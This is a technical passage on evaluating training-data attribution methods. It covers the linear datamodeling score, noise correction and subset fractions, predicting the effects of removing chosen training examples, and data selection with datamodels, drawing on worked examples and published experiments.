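For TRAK on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% relative to the score from all 300. This accuracy depends on averaging over 2,000 targets and on using 40 runs per subset to suppress the noise, and four subsets would give almost no information about a single target.

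All these savings come from models trained at α = 0.5, and the noise correction will probably be less effective at higher fractions. If the extrapolation above is right, only about 2% of the variance of two-run averages at α = 0.99 comes from the data. With 100 subsets, the estimate of the total variance has an error of about 14%, so subtracting the noise can't recover a share that small.

Vary and colleagues guard against this problem by keeping the corrected variance at or above a quarter of the observed variance. This floor leaves some attenuation uncorrected whenever ν/R is above 3. By the same extrapolation, ν/R would exceed 3 with two runs at α = 0.9, and a perfect method would still score only 0.83, but five runs would be enough for a full correction.

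### Equal scores with different joint effects

Even a noise-free LDS says little about how particular examples work together. The earlier example of two facts with two sources each, which Heidari and colleagues also use, makes this clear. Groups 1 and 2 supply one fact, groups 3 and 4 supply the other, and the model needs both facts. With xᵢ = 1 for an included group and 0 otherwise, the output is

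$$f=(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(x_3+x_4-x_3x_4)$$

The four groups play equivalent roles, so they get equal attribution scores. At α = 0.5, each has a datamodel weight of 0.375. Any method that adds up the scores must predict the same effect whichever two groups we remove.

| Groups removed from the full set | Predicted drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
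| 2 and 4 | 0.75 | 0 |

Removing groups 1 and 2 eliminates every source of one fact, while removing groups 1 and 3 leaves one source for each fact, so the model can still answer. Better estimates of the four scores can't distinguish these two cases, because the equal scores are already exact.

How the subsets are drawn determines whether the evaluation reveals the problem. If every subset contains exactly two groups, the summed scores are always equal and the correlation is undefined, even though the output is 1 for four of the six subsets and 0 for the other two. If each group is included independently with probability 0.5, the sums vary with the number of groups, and their ordinary correlation with the output is fairly high, at 0.76. At α = 0.9 it is only 0.43, although there is no training noise. Nonlinearity can therefore also cause a low score near α = 1, and the noise correction would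 not remove this effect.

As with R², additive effects from other examples can hide the problem. If the other examples contribute nine times as much variance to the output as these four groups, an additive method with exact weights has a correlation of 0.98 at α = 0.5, but its predictions for the pairs in the table are as wrong as before. Heidari and colleagues note that this limitation applies to every method that sums fixed scores, including MAGIC.

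### What to report with an LDS

An LDS is hard to interpret without the following details:

- the fraction α of the evaluation subsets, and the fraction used to train any models behind the attribution scores
- the number of subsets M and runs per subset R, and whether the runs share seeds across subsets
- the output, such as the margin or the loss
- the noise ratio ν at each fraction, with the score before and after correction
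- results for the same methods at two or more fractions

Shared seeds belong on the list because they can change the noise. If one seed raises the output by the same amount on every subset, this shift cancels when all the subsets use that seed, leaving only the noise that varies between subsets. Vary and colleagues share seeds this way for WikiText-2 but not for CIFAR-10 or QNLI, and adjust their noise estimate accordingly.

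One of the two fractions should usually be 0.5, so that readers can compare the result with earlier work, and the other should be close to the intended use. For example, someone who plans to filter out a tenth of a dataset would test at α = 0.9, while someone who wants to know which data matter in a small training set might test at 0.1 or 0.2. Raw scores at two fractions are not directly comparable because their noise ratios differ, but the rankings of the methods can be compared if each comparison uses the same retrained models.

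Scoring at an extra subset fraction can take more compute than the original test. At α = 0.5, training five models on each of 100 subsets takes as much compute as training 250 models on the full dataset. The CIFAR-10 extrapolation implies that the same attenuation requires 14 runs per subset at α = 0.9, equivalent to about 1,260 full models, and about 126 runs per subset at α = 0.99, equivalent to about 12,500. If the question is about one particular model, a fixed seed may be the only practical option for removals that small.

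## Predicting what happens when chosen data are removed

Practitioners fit datamodels on random subsets, but they often want to know what would happen if they removed particular examples from the full training set. In a linear datamodel, the constant term cancels when the prediction for the reduced set is subtracted from the prediction for the full set, so the predicted drop in the output is the sum of the removed examples' weights.

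Predicting the effect of removing chosen data differs from the fitting setup in two ways. The training set contains nearly all n examples instead of αn, and the removed examples are chosen deliberately instead of at random.

The difference in size between the full set and a random subset matters even when only one example is removed, because the full set contains more redundant examples. Each copy of the hairless-cat photograph has a weight of 2 at α = 0.5 but a leave-one-out effect of zero.

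The effect of removing a group also depends on the interactions between its members. Removing both cat copies lowers the margin by 4, which equals the sum of their weights at α = 0.5. No fixed pair of weights can predict every removal here correctly, because predicting the removal of either copy alone requires both weights to be zero, and they would then sum to 0 instead of 4.

The ten redundant examples, any one of which is enough for an output of 1, show how much the prediction depends on α.

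| Weights fitted at | Predicted drop, one removed | Predicted drop, all ten removed |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Actual drop from the full set | 0 | 1 |

The prediction for the whole group is right only when the subset fraction α is near 0.23. The right α is 0.5 for a redundant pair and about 0.05 for a hundred redundant examples, so no single α is right for all groups.

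If a group doesn't interact with the rest of the data, its joint effect equals its summed weight averaged over all subset fractions α from 0 to 1, which is why Shapley values add up correctly. A datamodel fitted at one fraction uses the summed weight at that fraction instead of the average. For a pair, the summed weight changes linearly with α, so its value at α = 0.5 equals the average. For ten redundant examples, it falls steeply from 10 at α = 0 to 0 at α = 1 and is already almost zero at α = 0.5.

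### Removing up to 1,280 images

Ilyas and colleagues tested such predictions on 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 satellite images from FMoW. For each target, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen by the largest datamodel weights, the most negative weights, or one of three other measures of closeness to the target or influence on it. They then retrained up to 20 times without the chosen images and compared the average margin with that of models trained on all the data.

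Predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 (weights fitted at α = 0.5) and 0.94 on FMoW (weights fitted at α = 0.75). The Pearson correlations were 0.96 and 0.90. This is impressive because random sampling almost never produces these training sets. At α = 0.5, the chance that a random subset leaves out 20 specified images is about one in a million.

They repeated the comparison with datamodels fitted at other fractions. They report qualitatively that the correlation stays strong, but that datamodels fitted at each fraction predict some kinds of removal better than others. This agrees with the calculations above but doesn't show which fraction to use for which removal.

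Ilyas and colleagues also looked for removals whose effects the method would fail to predict. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, the actual changes scattered more widely around the predictions, but the overall correlation stayed high. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight had a negligible effect, as predicted.

The zero-weight test is weaker than it looks because it removes images chosen at random. If the lasso had given zero weight to all ten members of a redundant group, a random draw of 2,560 images would almost certainly leave some of the ten in the training set, and the target's margin would hardly change. To find such a group, one would have to remove similar zero-weight images together.

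In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the training set close to the size used for fitting the datamodels. They removed a chosen group, trained on a random half of what was left, and compared the result with training on a random half of the full data. The datamodels predicted these changes too. The effect of removing a chosen group is therefore often predictable at the fitted size as well as in the full set, at least for ordinary photographs.

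Matching the size would not correct the prediction for the ten redundant examples. A random half of the training data nearly always contains at least one of them, so removing all ten lowers the average output by 0.999. The datamodel predicts a drop of only about 0.01, because about five of the ten are present and each has a weight of 0.002.

### How few images a prediction depends on

The same experiments also estimated how brittle individual predictions are. Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes models misclassify it on average, with the average margin falling below zero. Trying every set is impossible, so they used the datamodel at α = 0.5 to guide the search.

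For each of the 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the training images with the largest weights, in groups of 10 to 1,280, and retrained 20 times for each group size. They then interpolated to find the group size at which the average margin would reach zero. Removing that many images caused only 67% of the test images to be misclassified. Removing 20% more raised this to 92%, so they included the extra 20% in their estimates.

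For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer chosen training images, at most 0.5% of the training set, was enough to flip the prediction. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The best alternative selection method had to remove more than 600 to flip a fifth. Mislabeling images has a larger effect than removing them, because it adds false evidence as well as taking away true evidence. For half of the test images, mislabeling 35 chosen training images flipped the prediction.

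These results depend less on the size of the weights than the correlations might suggest, because the datamodel only ranked the training images and retraining measured the effect of removing them. Halving every weight would have led to the same removals and the same estimates.

The estimates are upper limits, since a smaller set might also flip the prediction. Statisticians have studied this problem in simpler models. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) examines methods that pick the examples with the largest individual influence, and shows that they fail because a group's influence can differ from the sum of its members' influences. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes a related problem called masking, in which one outlier hides the effect of another.

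A common remedy is to remove the most influential example, recalculate all the influences, and repeat. This adaptive search often helps, but it can fail. Suppose the training set contains the two cat copies and an unrelated example that adds 1 to the margin. The unrelated example is the most damaging single removal, but the most damaging pair is the two copies, whose removal lowers the margin by 4. The search removes the unrelated example first, so it can never reach that pair. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) explains that, in general, such searches can fail because the most influential set of one size need not contain the most influential set of a smaller size.

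Datamodel weights at α = 0.5 give the right answer for the pair but the wrong one for the single removal, because each copy has a weight of 2 and the unrelated example has a weight of 1. For larger redundant groups, even α = 0.5 is too high, so some of the 300 images may be more brittle than estimated.

### High correlation with the wrong scale

Like the LDS, these correlations do not depend on the scale of the predictions, so they can be close to 1 even when the predicted effects are far too large or too small.

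Pooling many targets can also hide errors that differ between them. Suppose a datamodel predicts the effects exactly for half the targets and predicts half the true effect for the rest. If the predictions average zero and are equally spread in both groups, the pooled Pearson correlation is still 0.95. The removals in Ilyas and colleagues' data also vary widely in size and direction. This variation raises the pooled correlation, as differences between targets did in their test on random subsets.

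The correlation was also higher within each way of choosing images to remove than across all five together. This suggests that the relation between predicted and actual effects differs somewhat from one kind of removal to another.

The clearest evidence that predictions can rank the effects of removing data well but get their sizes wrong comes from simpler models. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, fitted logistic regressions to five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each. The groups held from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and most were chosen so that their examples would affect the model in similar ways, for example because they shared a feature. Influence functions, which extrapolate from tiny changes to the full training set, gave predictions whose Spearman correlations with the actual effects were 0.89 to 0.99. But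 the predicted sizes could be far off, and most were too small.

A training example with ten copies shows how this happens. Influence functions divide the gradient of the removed data by the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Suppose each copy contributes one unit of curvature in a certain direction and regularization contributes the only other unit, for a total of 11. The prediction always divides by 11, but removing r copies leaves only 11 − r units, so the actual effect is about 11/(11 − r) times the prediction.

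This ratio is 1.1 for one copy, 1.8 for five and 5.5 for nine. Predicted and actual effects both rise with every copy removed, so their rank correlation is exactly 1. Koh and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated examples. They also construct cases in which the pattern fails, so the high correlations on real data are not guaranteed elsewhere.

MAGIC, the method that differentiates through training, also starts from the full training set, so it avoids the change in surrounding data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC's predictions had the right size without rescaling. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on the same linear predictor, which gives each example a score and adds up the scores for any removed subset. This sum leaves out interactions between the removed examples. The ten redundant examples, for instance, would each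 get a score near zero. Ilyas and Engstrom removed examples at random, so they didn't test how accurate the scale would be for such a group.

### A formula for groups

Saunshi and colleagues derive exactly what the sum of weights leaves out. Let S be a random subset that includes each example with probability α, and let I be the group to remove. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the average drop in the output as

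$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(S)-f(S\setminus I)\right]=\alpha\sum_{i\in I}w_i-\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq I\\|T|\ge 2}}(-1)^{|T|}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{|T|/2}c_T$$

The coefficients c_T come from the earlier split of f into uncorrelated parts, one for each set T of training examples. The weights are multiplied by α because each member of the group is in S only with probability α, and removing an example that isn't in S has no effect.

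For the two cat copies at α = 0.5, each weight is 2 and the pair's coefficient is −1. The formula gives 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. The direct calculation also gives 3, because the average margin over random subsets is 1 and the margin without either copy is −2.

The multiplier (α/(1 − α))^(|T|/2) is 1 for every group size at α = 0.5. At α = 0.75 it is 3 for a pair and 243 for a set of ten, while at α = 0.1 it is only 1/9 for a pair. The coefficients also change with α, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine the error. Still, its growth at high fractions means that small interactions among many examples can add up to a large effect when all of those examples are removed at once.

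Saunshi and colleagues also prove a limit on the total interaction term. It is at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-|I|/2}\sqrt{B_{\ge 2}}$$

where B≥2 is the mean squared error of the best linear datamodel. For ten examples at α = 0.5, the limit is 32 times the typical error on random subsets, and for a thousand examples it is too large to be useful. A good fit on random subsets therefore guarantees almost nothing about a large chosen group. In practice, as Saunshi and colleagues point out, the effects that Ilyas and colleagues measured grew in proportion to the number of removed images or more slowly.

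To show that the gap can be real, they consider an output that is 1 if more than half of a group of related examples is present and 0 otherwise. When α is above 0.5, their Lemma 4.2 says that removing g members together has at least

$$\frac{(2(1-\alpha))^{-(g-1)}}{g}$$

times the effect of the g separate removals added up. For ten examples at α = 0.75 this is 2⁹/10, or about 51. At that fraction a random subset usually contains far more than half of the group, so losing one member hardly ever matters, but losing ten can push it below the threshold.

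Their proof uses approximations that suit removing a small part of a large group. An exact calculation gives a ratio of about 69 when the ten come from a group of 100, and about 33 when they come from a group of 40. The figure of 51 is therefore not a strict minimum for small groups, but the gap is large in both cases.

With the S-shaped probability curve described earlier, the gap disappears if the datamodel predicts log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of the correct class are the number of group members present minus 5. With all ten present, the probability is 0.993. Removing one lowers it by 0.011, so the effects of ten separate removals add up to 0.11, while removing all ten together lowers it by 0.99. In log-odds, each removal subtracts 1 and removing all ten together subtracts 10, so the interaction coefficients are all zero and the sum of weights gives the exact change.

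Margins behave similarly, which may largely explain why Ilyas and colleagues' predictions worked so well. But using margins only avoids the problem of probabilities leveling off near 0 and 1. If a second copy of a photograph adds nothing to the margin itself, the examples are still redundant and the sum of their weights can still be wrong.

### Choosing a whole training set

Some researchers have used datamodels to choose an entire training set, which then differs much more from the random subsets than a training set with a few hundred images removed. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry selected text for language models from a pool of about 217 million passages. They used TRAK to estimate how much each passage would lower the loss on examples from chosen target tasks, averaged the estimates for each passage, and kept the passages with the best averages.

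They tested the selections by training new models. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on text selected for reading comprehension, trivia and passage completion together matched the average accuracy, on 15 other benchmarks, of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random text with twice the compute. Selecting text for its similarity to Wikipedia and books did no better than random choice. Training on the passages that the datamodels ranked worst for a reading task gave poorer results than training on random ones, so the ranking could identify unhelpful passages as well as helpful ones.

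The improvement was uneven. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 25.5% on one question-answering benchmark but fell from 44.9% to 42.3% on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. Models trained on text chosen to target passage completion alone did worse on world knowledge than models trained on random text.

Selection needs only a useful ranking, as the brittleness search did, so this success doesn't mean that the datamodels predicted the new models' losses accurately. A linear datamodel also gives a passage the same value no matter how many similar passages are already selected, so it can fill the training set with redundant text. The experiments date from early 2024 and used small models by current standards, but this redundancy problem affects any method that ranks examples once and keeps the top of the list.

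### Targeted removal in language models

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests of attribution for language models. One is the linear datamodeling score, and the other checks whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. Neither requires removing the top-ranked examples and retraining, but a few recent experiments have done this.

*DATE-LM* (2025) put false facts into training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each entity and retrained. The retrained models repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler baselines had.

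Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from biology texts related to biosecurity. They scored every token with MAGIC and retrained without the 10% that seemed to help most on a biosecurity test. The loss on that test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10%. They also describe a case in which filtering by attribution scores reduced emergent misalignment (broad bad behavior that appears after narrow fine-tuning) about as well as a leading classifier of harmful text, or better.

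These experiments are good evidence that attribution can find data that matter in large language models, but they don't establish whether the sum of the scores correctly predicts the size of the effect. The 21-fold difference between chosen and random tokens would be the same whether that sum had predicted a rise of 0.01 or 0.6. None of these experiments varies the subset fraction, so the only detailed comparison of removals across fractions is still the one on images.

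### Checking predictions before using them

Anyone who plans to rely on predicted removals can test the scale with a modest number of training runs.

1. Choose 10 to 20 groups to remove from the full training set. Include groups of several sizes with the largest weights, some with negative weights, and at least one set of near-duplicates or other images that look interchangeable.
2. Write down the sum of the weights for each group before retraining.
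3. Train about 20 models without each group, and at least as many on the full data. Average the outputs on each target.
4. For each target, plot the actual drop against the predicted drop, and fit a line. Record its slope as well as the correlation. A slope of 1 means that the scale is right.
5. If the slope is far from 1, fit datamodels at a lower and a higher fraction and compare their predictions for the same removals.
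6. Test the chosen fraction on new groups, since the earlier ones helped to select it.

With 15 groups, this takes about 300 models plus those trained on the full data, compared with the 300,000 that Ilyas and colleagues trained to fit their CIFAR-10 datamodels at α = 0.5. If margins have a standard deviation of 1 between seeds, the difference between two averages of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.3, so the predicted drops should be well above 0.3. Using the same data order in every run can remove some of the noise. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does this when comparing the effects of deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same 1,600 of 64,000 fine-tuning examples.

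A slope above 1 means the actual drops are larger than predicted. The fraction is probably too high if the removed images can replace one another, and too low if the target needs every one of them. A slope that increases with group size is a sign of redundancy that no single fraction will correct for. In that case, it is safer to use a datamodel with interactions between groups or to retrain directly.

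A wrong slope can also have causes other than the subset fraction. The lasso shrinks every weight, which makes the predicted drops too small. Picking the largest weights makes them too large, because some of those weights are large by chance. Ilyas and colleagues suggest a two-stage fit, in which the lasso selects the examples and a second regression estimates only their weights. Using separate models for the second stage avoids counting the same chance errors twice, and it takes much less compute than training a new pool of models at another α.
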